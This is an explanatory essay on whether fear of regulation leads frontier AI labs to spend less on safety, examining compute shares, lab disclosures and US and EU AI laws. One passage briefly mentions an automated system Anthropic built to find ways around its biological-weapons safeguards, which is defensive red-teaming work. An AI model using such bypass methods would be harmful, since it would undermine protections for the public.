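# Does the belief that regulation ruins AI labs reduce their spending on safety?

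## The claim and the rules it concerns

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the best-known American ones. Legislators in Europe and in some US states have written rules for these companies since 2024. A recurring objection is that a lab that obeys the rules will lose to a rival that doesn't have to. If the people who run the labs believe this, the belief itself could lead them to spend less on making their models safe. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of that effect from inside a lab, so the evidence for or against it is indirect.

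Two chief executives took nearly opposite positions about five weeks apart in 2026. On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that any policy slowing American model releases, "even by a month", could put American leadership at significant risk. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for government to have legal power to block dangerous releases from any large developer.

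The two companies build similar products and would fall under the same American laws, so the burden of those laws alone can't explain why one executive warns against delay and the other asks for it. Zuckerberg's position is also less absolute than the line about a month suggests. He accepts that when American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking more time over new risks may lead to safer solutions.

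### What a lab divides up

Much of the argument comes down to computing power, or compute: the chips, data centers and electricity that a lab runs. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes three uses for it. Some of it answers customers' requests, which engineers call inference. Some goes to capability research, the work of building stronger models, and some to safety research, which is meant to reduce the harm that models might do. All three draw on the same chips, so the shares have to add up to one:

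i + x + s = 1

The share for customers is i, the share for capability research is x, and the share for safety research is s. In Gan's baseline, x is 50 percent and s is 5 percent, which leaves 45 percent for customers. These figures are inputs to a scenario, not any lab's accounts.

Under this equation, a lab cannot cut s without raising x or i, so a real cut in the safety share must show up as a larger share for research or for serving customers. But the amount of compute spent on safety can rise even as its share falls, because the total keeps growing. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. If a lab's safety share slipped from 5 to 3 percent over that period, its safety researchers would have a fifth more compute than before. A critic could then truthfully describe the budget as a cut, while a spokesman could truthfully describe it as an increase.

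Safety investment includes money, staff time and accepted delay as well as compute. A lab that holds back a finished model for a month of extra testing may use few chips in that month, but it loses a month of sales and perhaps its lead. Zuckerberg was writing about this kind of loss.

### The claim in four links

"Fear of regulation makes labs skimp on safety" sounds like one claim. It is really four, and it fails if any one of them fails:

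1. The people who decide a lab's budget believe that regulation would ruin its position against rivals.
2. That belief is at least partly distinct from the real costs of the rules.
3. The belief changes the lab's budget.
4. The change is a reduction in safety investment.

The people in the first link are the executives who allocate chips and headcount, and their views may be quite different from those of the policy staff who write to legislators. "Ruin" is also a strong word, since executives can find a rule expensive without expecting their company to lose because of it. The companies also differ. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and describes only Meta as rejecting the premise of review before release. Zuckerberg's warning about the month concerns a country. A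 rule that slowed every American lab equally might help China gain on the United States without changing Meta's position against OpenAI. Competitive framing, the habit of presenting regulation mainly as a threat to one's position against rivals, easily blurs the difference between a country's position and a company's.

People most often skip the second link. If executives correctly estimate what the rules would cost them, their belief has no effect beyond that of the rules themselves. Reducing the cost of compliance would then change the budget, but giving executives better information would not. Suppose a reporting duty would occupy ten employees, but the executives expect it to occupy a hundred. If they freeze hiring on the safety team to make room for those hundred posts, the law accounts for ten of them and the mistaken belief for the other ninety.

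The third link can fail if the belief affects only a lab's policy work. A lab that fears a bill might hire lobbyists without changing how it allocates its chips.

The fourth link concerns whether the belief lowers safety spending or raises it, which is far from obvious. A lab that expects a harsh law has some reason to spend more on safety, either to prepare for the law or to make it look unnecessary. In a small example from Meta, Zuckerberg warned against delay and announced in the same essay that the company's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He gave no budget figure, and a cynic will call the announcement public relations. Still, under the simple version of the claim, we would not expect an executive who voices this fear to add a safety procedure in the same document.

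The claim is that labs spend less on safety when executives expect regulation to cost more, if the actual cost of regulation and the pressure from rivals stay the same. A proper test would need to account for both, because they rarely stay the same in practice. When a legislature takes up a strict bill, the expected and actual costs rise together. When a rival releases a stronger model, competitive pressure rises, and executives probably grow more nervous about rules at the same time. So even a clear correlation between executives' worry about regulation and low safety spending would be weak evidence that the worry causes the low spending.

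### Belief, message and pressure

An executive who says that regulation would hand the race to a rival may sincerely believe it. The executive may also say it because it helps in negotiations with legislators, a motive that doesn't depend on believing it. Zuckerberg's warning appears in an essay that also asks for fewer restrictions on training data and defends distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. He may well believe the warning, but a company making such requests has reason to describe refusal as dangerous, and a reader can't tell how much of the warning comes from that.

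The same doubt applies to executives who ask for rules. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei himself mentions that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. Public statements are therefore weak evidence for the first link, whether they support or oppose regulation. Sincerity and self-interest are also hard to separate in one person, since people tend to come to believe what benefits them.

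Competitive pressure is also a separate matter, because it can exist without regulation. In Meta's essay, for example, Zuckerberg argues that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that withholds a substantial amount of compute from self-improvement will fall behind. A lab in a country with no AI laws would face the same pressure.

Gan models this kind of pressure with three labs that each choose how much compute to put into capability research. The first to reach a system better than human scientists in every domain has the best chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all three stand to gain. Each lab therefore gets the whole benefit of its own speed and bears only part of the danger. Gan calculates that, with half of compute going to research, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up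 over the whole period) by 0.083. The labs in the model still choose not to delay. Their impatience and their disregard for the other labs' share of the danger would justify that choice only if the delay lowered the hazard by 0.0075 or less. Gan attributes the rest of their reluctance to competition for the prize.

These figures deserve some caution because Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, then fitted the strength of the contest to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to cause such behavior, and nobody has observed that it is that strong. He also holds the safety share fixed at 5 percent, so the model is about haste and doesn't directly address safety budgets. It does show that labs can race hard, against their joint interest, without a regulator.

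When a company cuts its safety tests short because a rival is about to release a model, commentators may blame fear of regulation, fear of the rival, or both. If the rival is the only cause, convincing executives not to fear regulation would not make the tests any longer.

### The rules at issue

"Regulation" in these arguments can mean anything from a duty to publish a document to a government veto over releases. The main laws and agreements as of December 2026 are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act and a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies. The thresholds in the table are given as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough measure of its size and cost.

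| Instrument | Whom it covers | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers, with the same two thresholds | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Enacted; duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
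| AI Act (European Union) | Providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | None | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that states which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees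 who report dangers. The catastrophes it concerns are single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

The law sets no minimum for safety spending and no standard that a model must meet before release, but it lets the state's attorney general penalize a lab for breaking its own framework. This gives the framework some force, but it also gives a lab worried about penalties a reason to promise little. A $1 million penalty is modest, at about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and far less for the biggest labs.

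New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act follows the same pattern after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the legislature. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. Anthropic says California and New York law already require frameworks and system cards (the reports on tests and risks that labs publish with a model), though New York's requirements don't start until January.

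The European rules go further than the American ones. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that it carries "systemic risk", and the provider must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that gives companies one way to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, managers should ensure that the people responsible for these risks have enough staff, money and computing power. No other text in the table addresses safety investment so directly, although the code specifies no amounts. Meta declined to sign the code that month, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The maximum fines are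 much larger than the American ones. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or take it off the European market.

Neither state law makes a lab wait for permission, so neither would cause the lost month Zuckerberg describes. His essay objects to a fixed process and timeline for government review before release. He would rather give the government partly trained models while training continues. The fear he expresses is therefore mainly about rules that might come. The expectation of a binding rule before it exists is a regulatory threat, and evidence on the four links has to separate it from the burden of laws already in force.

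### Washington's part

The federal government has put much of its effort into preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the administration turned to Congress with the *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which was still a proposal when a policy archive copied it that July.

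Congress was still considering how to regulate frontier AI in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, urged the administration to publish its own framework for overseeing the technology (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In November, Amodei was still proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For a lab's planners, this means that the state laws stand for now, but a weaker or stronger federal law could still replace them.

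The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. Its name follows an order issued that day, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). They agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into outside systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and ensures that the company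 fixes any problems they identify.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Its text suggests only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that those involved interpreted the accord differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Gan notes that it carries no penalties and does not limit how fast a lab develops. Audits and board committees cost money and staff time, so a company that keeps its word will spend something on safety that no law required. If it breaks its word, its rivals have no legal means of enforcing the promise.

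## What counts as safety investment and what labs disclose

Researchers need a way to measure safety spending before they can test whether a belief lowers it. Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that a lab devotes to reducing harm from its models, plus the delays it accepts for that purpose. It is easy to confuse with compliance spending and product reliability. Compliance spending goes toward meeting a legal duty and showing that the lab has met it, whether or not harm falls. Reliability work helps a model do its job with fewer crashes and wrong answers. A bank that pays for a more accurate chatbot is paying for reliability. Training that stops the same chatbot from helping someone grow a pathogen is safety investment, though the bank probably wouldn't notice if that training were missing.

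### Money, staff, chips and delay

Money is the easiest of the four to add up, but it may be a poor measure of what a rich lab gives up for safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion. A company with that much cash could hire a hundred more safety researchers with little effect on its finances. Chips are scarcer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. Using chips for a safety experiment therefore displaces something else the company wanted to do, which isn't obviously true of spending money.

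Staff time spent on safety is hard to count because much safety work happens outside safety teams. Anthropic writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that many of the goals need people from many departments to work together. An engineer who spends a month tightening access to model files is helping with one of those goals, but a count of people with "safety" in their job titles would leave her out.

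Compute has the advantage that outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But some safety work needs hardly any. In his model, Gan assumes that half of what a lab normally learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, for instance because it comes from studying models already in use. He compares the rate of learning with that of a lab that gives safety 5 percent of its compute:

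y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s / 5)

Here s is the safety share in percent, and y is 1 when s is 5. Doubling the share to 10 percent raises learning by only about a fifth, and halving it to 2.5 percent lowers learning by about 15 percent. Gan assumed these values and did not estimate them from data. If they are even roughly right, a lab that cuts its safety compute loses a smaller percentage of its safety knowledge than of its safety compute.

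Delaying a model's release does not appear as a line in a lab's budget. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. The cost of the delay depends partly on how the company used its chips in the meantime. If customers were already queuing for older models, the chips stayed busy and the company lost less revenue than four months of sales would suggest, though it may have lost some of its lead.

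Moving compute to safety also causes delay, so counting both the compute and the delay would count the same investment twice. Gan describes a lab that takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Each percentage point of compute that the lab moves from capability research to safety adds about 0.11 months, or three days, to that time. Four months spent holding back a finished model should be counted separately.

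### Hard cases

A lot of training makes a model both safer and easier to sell. A model that reliably does what its user meant is less likely to delete the wrong files, and customers will pay for that. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for reporting how labs use their chips. The system would count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also favor a broad definition. They would rather label some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress, because companies might redescribe their activities to escape a limit.

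That rule is reasonable for limiting capability research but poor for counting safety investment, because it would exclude some of the most useful safety work. Counting all the mixed work as safety is no better, since it would credit a lab for training it would have done anyway for profit. It makes more sense to keep two totals, one with the mixed work and one without. If fear of regulation does lower safety spending, the effect should be easier to find in the total without mixed work, because mixed work helps pay for itself and executives worried about regulation have less reason to cut it.

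Security against theft raises a similar problem. Anthropic lists it first among the four areas of its roadmap, ahead of alignment, policy and safeguards against misuse. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, so preventing theft prevents harm. But the model is also the company's most valuable property, and a lab with no interest in safety would still protect it. Only security beyond what a lab would pay for on commercial grounds should count as safety investment, and outsiders can rarely tell how much that is.

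One Anthropic project probably counts as safety investment. The company built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, partly to find out how much such security would reduce productivity. A company protecting only its profits would be less likely to consider slowing its researchers that much. Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase by 15 May 2026 but moved the date to 30 September so that the same people could work on a broader set of security improvements. An outsider who saw only the delay might report a cut in safety spending, but by Anthropic's account, the effort had moved to another safety goal where it expected a larger benefit.

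A single document can also involve both compliance spending and safety investment, as with the summary of risk assessments that SB 53 requires. Paying lawyers to draft and check the summary is compliance spending, while paying scientists to test whether the model could help build a weapon is safety investment, provided that a bad result could change what the lab does. The tests are still beneficial if the law requires them, but if the lab would have run them anyway, the law added only the paperwork.

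Policy work is less clearly safety investment. Anthropic includes it in its roadmap, where one goal is a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators. Such work might reduce harm across the industry, but it is hard to distinguish from lobbying, and most of the harm it could prevent would come from other companies' models. It is better to count it separately from a lab's safety investment.

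A postponed release counts as safety investment only if the model was otherwise ready and the lab waited to reduce harm. Labs also postpone models because they are short of chips or because the product isn't good enough. Outsiders can't tell these delays apart, and labs have an incentive to describe commercial delays as safety precautions.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

On 17 September 2026, days after Amodei called for labs to slow down, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research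 took about 12 percent in the same week. The two figures may overlap, because AI agents can also do safety research.

Frontier labs rarely publish a safety share with a stated total and period. Anthropic's figure has both, but it is the company's own estimate and covers only eight days. A large training run during those days would have lowered the safety share even if safety researchers used as much compute as usual. If the run had doubled research compute for that period, the same safety work would have taken 12 percent without the run. A figure for a single period also can't show whether Anthropic's safety share has risen or fallen.

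In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining the risks of AI. Most readers would expect that to mean more than 6 percent of research compute, but the description and the figure can both be accurate. "Efforts" could include staff, security and public advocacy, and safety researchers may use fewer chips per person than colleagues who train large models. A lab could plausibly have 15 percent of its researchers working on safety and devote 6 percent of its research compute to it.

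Anthropic also writes that it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated on the pace of development. So the company seems to think it divides its compute partly with rivals in mind. This is modest evidence that competition holds down safety spending, but not that fear of regulation does. If anything, Anthropic was describing labs that would accept more restraint, and perhaps more rules, and spend their compute differently as a result.

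Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations monitor the figures from inside the company. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Evaluators should therefore find it easier to check how much compute the lab used than whether the lab was right to count it as safety research.

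### One budget, several percentages

A safety share means little without its denominator, the total by which someone divides the safety spending. Dean and Larsen give an invented disclosure that makes a convenient example. Out of 100 units of compute, 64 go to capability research and 4 to research with little effect on capability. Another 4 run classifiers, programs that watch customers' requests for signs of misuse. Serving customers takes 19 units, 2 more serve customers in ways that feed back into training, and 7 sit idle. If all 4 units of non-capability research are safety research, the same lab can truthfully publish any of these figures:

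| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research (4 units) | All compute (100) | 4.0 percent |
| Safety research (4) | Compute in use (93) | 4.3 percent |
| Safety research (4) | All research compute (68) | 5.9 percent |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8.0 percent |

Changing the definition of safety makes an even bigger difference. Suppose that 6 of the 64 capability units went to training that also made the model safer. If the lab counted those 6 units as safety, safety's share of research compute would rise from 5.9 to 14.7 percent, even though the lab's chips would be doing the same work.

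The choice of denominator also matters when comparing Anthropic with economists' models. In Gan's baseline, safety gets 5 percent of all compute and capability research gets 50 percent, so safety's share of research compute is 5 out of 55, or about 9 percent. That is about one and a half times the 6 percent Anthropic reported.

Converting the 6 percent into a share of Anthropic's total compute requires guessing how much compute went to research and development. Gan calculates from the company's prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73 percent for research, model development, internal use and free users. If 73 percent of compute went to research and development, safety work took about 4.4 percent of the total. Gan also cites an outside estimate that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's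 compute spending in 2025, which would make the safety share 3.6 percent. These conversions mix dollars with chip time and combine figures from different periods, so they don't support an estimate more precise than "around 4 percent".

The percentage a lab spends on safety can also change because the denominator changes, even if safety spending does not. Gan cites outside estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Those estimates include some safety work but don't separate it out. If safety had taken 4 percent of all OpenAI's compute in both years, its share of research compute would have risen from 5.3 to 8 percent. The company could then have announced a large increase in its commitment to safety, even though the percentage rose only because customers were using a larger share of the compute.

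### When the share falls and the amount rises

When a lab's total compute grows quickly, its safety researchers can get more compute even as their share falls. According to Gan, Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If its research compute kept growing at that rate after July 2026, the safety share could fall from 6 to 2 percent within a year, and safety researchers would still have a third more compute than before.

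Whether they would be better off depends on how the work scales. If safety researchers mostly run experiments of a fixed size, the amount of compute matters, and a third more compute means a third more experiments. If they must test ever larger models, with more abilities to check and more places where faults can occur, their share of total compute is probably the better measure. In Gan's model, safety learning depends on the share and not on the amount, though he also works out a version in which part of it grows with the square root of total compute. Nobody knows whether the amount or the share matters more, and it probably differs between kinds of safety work.

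The amount a lab spends on safety isn't a perfect guide either, because labs sometimes find cheaper ways to do the same work. Anthropic built an automated system that searches for ways around its biological-weapons safeguards and compared it with bounties paid to outside researchers. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. The company also stopped routinely running an extra check on a sample of its training data after the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Either change could lower safety spending without making a model more dangerous.

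### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI had put a number on safety compute before Anthropic did. In 2023, as Gan notes, it promised to devote 20 percent of its compute over the next four years to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, so later growth would not increase the amount promised. If its total compute had merely doubled each year, the promised amount would have been 1.25 percent of the total by the end of the four years, and OpenAI could have kept its promise while safety's share fell to that level.

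By the available accounts, OpenAI didn't keep its promise of 20 percent of compute for the safety team. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that its compute never came close to that share. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders resigned. Jan Leike, one of the two, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He complained about commercial priorities and did not say that OpenAI had limited the team's compute because it feared regulators, so the episode is better evidence that competition reduces safety budgets than that fear of regulation does.

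Outside experts have asked for more than OpenAI promised. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is less than a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" covers more than safety research, but these differences in definition would have to be very large to explain the gap.

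### What the company tells investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for prospective investors filed on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty legally allows them to put safety ahead of some profit, but it doesn't commit the company to spending any particular amount on safety.

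The compute figures that Gan takes from the prospectus separate spending on paying customers from everything else, which includes safety research, model training and free users. Paying customers' share of compute spending fell from at most 38 percent in 2025 to at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The remaining share therefore grew, but the figures don't show whether safety research got any of the increase.

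Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and tries to make it sound as much like a normal company as possible. But in his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He gives no total. Neither description can substitute for accounts, and the company has an obvious motive for each. Investors may worry that caution will reduce their returns, while legislators and the public want to hear that the company is willing to lose money.

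### What better disclosure would need

Dean and Larsen suggest that each lab log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability and other work, and publish the share of each, perhaps every two weeks. The lab would also describe about 30 of the projects it classed as non-capability work, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each used. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen recommend that labs first put these reports in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel where a false statement carries real liability.

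If several labs reported every two weeks what share of their resources went to safety, it would be much easier to test the claim that fear of regulation reduces safety spending. A researcher could check whether that share fell after a strict bill advanced, and whether it fell further at labs whose executives had objected most. Neither comparison is possible with one week of data from one company.

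Even audited figures could be inaccurate, because once a regulator or the public judges labs by their safety share, labs have a reason to call more of their work safety. Dean and Larsen accept that this can happen without deliberate deception. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to game the system. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the possible error is larger than the 4 percent that goes to non-capability research in their example. An auditor might then not notice that a lab had halved its safety research, though it could still confirm that the lab had slowed its capability work by half.

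## Why regulation is said to ruin a lab, and what compliance costs

People who warn that regulation will ruin AI companies have at least four different fears: Chinese developers might overtake American ones, a delay might let a domestic rival win, compliance might cost more than small companies can afford, and liability and conflicting state laws might make a release too risky. Speakers often mix these fears, but they depend on different facts. The same law can be cheap for a large lab and expensive for a small one, and complying with a law can take a lot of time even if it costs little money.

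### Falling behind China

Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*. He went on to promise "pro-growth AI policies", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. His warning was about the survival of an industry and didn't mention China.

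By September 2026 Vance was more willing to consider rules, and China had become his reason for limiting them. In IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), he says the government wants to "regulate smartly" while keeping the United States ahead in a long race with the Chinese. He also compares the AI companies' requests for regulation to "a Trojan horse", without explaining what he thinks they hope to gain. The day before, President Trump had made the point about China more bluntly, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, 2026).

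Zuckerberg's warning about a month's delay is the most specific form of this argument. It holds only if the American lead is short enough for a month to matter, the rules slow American labs more than Chinese ones, and a country that falls behind loses something it can't easily win back. Trump asserted the third premise, which is the hardest to test. But Zuckerberg doesn't want the government to protect American labs by banning Chinese models, which he called "not an effective solution" (Constantin, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*).

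### Falling behind a rival at home

Executives seldom say openly that they oppose a rule because it would help another American company, but Zuckerberg comes close. He objects to "a rigid process and review timeline", and Fortune (2026) quotes his call to remove "the hurdles that make it harder for American open source models to compete". Open source here means that anyone can download a model's trained parameters, or weights. He presents foreign developers as the competition, but Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* points out that flexible rules for open models would also give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

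This argument requires a rule that delays one lab more than its rivals, or takes effect at a worse time for it. Something like that happened in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. Cohere, a Canadian developer that markets itself as an alternative to American providers, then received a "huge" number of inquiries, according to *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* (Riehl, 2026). Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had been planning for such a cutoff for years, according to *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026).

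So customers do look elsewhere when a government stops one company from serving them. But inquiries may not lead to contracts, and Cohere had good reason to advertise them. The block also didn't ruin Anthropic, which had $131 billion in cash a few months later. Some of that money presumably came from investors, so it doesn't show that the company lost no sales. Still, the company comfortably survived a direct government order, which is a much harsher measure than a reporting duty.

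The same fear may explain why labs ask to slow down together. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all said in September that they supported a coordinated slowdown, Romoser and colleagues report. Days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody involved had said which model would be delayed. Executives who feared losing customers by waiting alone would behave this way, but so would executives who wanted credit for restraint without slowing down.

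### Costs that small companies can't spread

A duty that costs every company the same amount is a larger burden for a small company. In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, published a "Little Tech Agenda" that called bad government policies the number one threat to small technology companies. Their argument assumes that much of the cost is fixed, that the law doesn't exempt small companies, and that small companies can't pass the cost on to customers.

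Gomez makes a related complaint about who writes the rules. In The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026), he objects to leaving safety to a small group of Silicon Valley companies, and in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he calls their plan a cartel. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. His main historical example is the credit-rating business. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognized three firms whose ratings counted for its capital rules, but it never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, protected by "a barrier the regulator itself had built".

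The barrier in this example was the lack of a published standard for recognition, rather than the cost of compliance. A new rating firm could have had plenty of money and still failed to get recognized. The example is relevant to AI rules that let a regulator or an industry body decide who may release or audit a model. It is much less relevant to a duty to publish a document, which any company can fulfill without permission.

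### Liability and fifty sets of rules

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, complained to the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that American states could produce "50 new regulations". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called the current patchwork "regulation without transparent or complete rules", as Pielemeier and colleagues report. Huang objects to the number of laws, while Smith objects to the difficulty of knowing what they require. Microsoft has supported some regulation, proposing in its 2023 policy blueprint that a new regulator license the most capable models.

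This argument works only if the laws conflict or at least require separate work, and if the penalties are large enough to change a decision about release. California's and New York's laws don't conflict much so far. They use the same thresholds, and a lab can usually satisfy both deadlines for reporting an incident by meeting New York's shorter one. A true conflict would arise if one state required a disclosure that another prohibited.

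Liability is a particular problem for open models. A company that serves a model from its own computers can correct it or switch it off, but a company that has published the weights can't get them back. A rule that made developers liable for whatever others later did with their models could end open releases while leaving closed ones profitable. That may be one reason many large AI companies signed a letter by Nvidia's Huang in favor of open-weight models in July 2026 (Nichols 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Cohere signed it, but Anthropic didn't. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, because more companies running models means more customers for its chips.

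### What the tests and paperwork cost

The most useful estimate of compliance costs for frontier labs comes from Scott Alexander's 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considers the duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. The most expensive duty seems to be testing whether a model can attack infrastructure or help build biological weapons. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, do similar tests, and he puts their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allows $25 million for a lab to do the same work itself.

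He expected the next generation of models to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. The $25 million of testing would add between about 0.03% and 0.1% to that cost. At the $59.36 billion a quarter that PPC Land reports for Meta's advertising revenue, the company takes in $25 million in a little under an hour.

Alexander then asked some people who work at AI labs whether a thousandth seemed right. They told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, about 1 percent of the cost of training, or $250 million for a $25 billion run. Their answer makes sense for companies with more money than experienced staff. A lab can easily pay for another set of tests, but somebody who understands the model has to design them, interpret the results and explain them to lawyers, and each extra approval can delay a release.

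Neither number is precise. Alexander doesn't say how many people he asked or what they did, and he supports AI safety and wants to show that the rules are cheap. But his $25 million probably overstates the cost the laws add, because the big labs ran many of these tests before any law required them.

California and New York don't appear to have published estimates of what their laws cost a lab. The European Commission did publish one when it proposed the AI Act in 2021, but for a different kind of product, "high-risk" AI systems such as software for sorting job applications. It estimated that bringing a system worth about €170,000 into line with the rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is 5 to 9 percent of the system's value, a much larger share than 1 percent of a training run.

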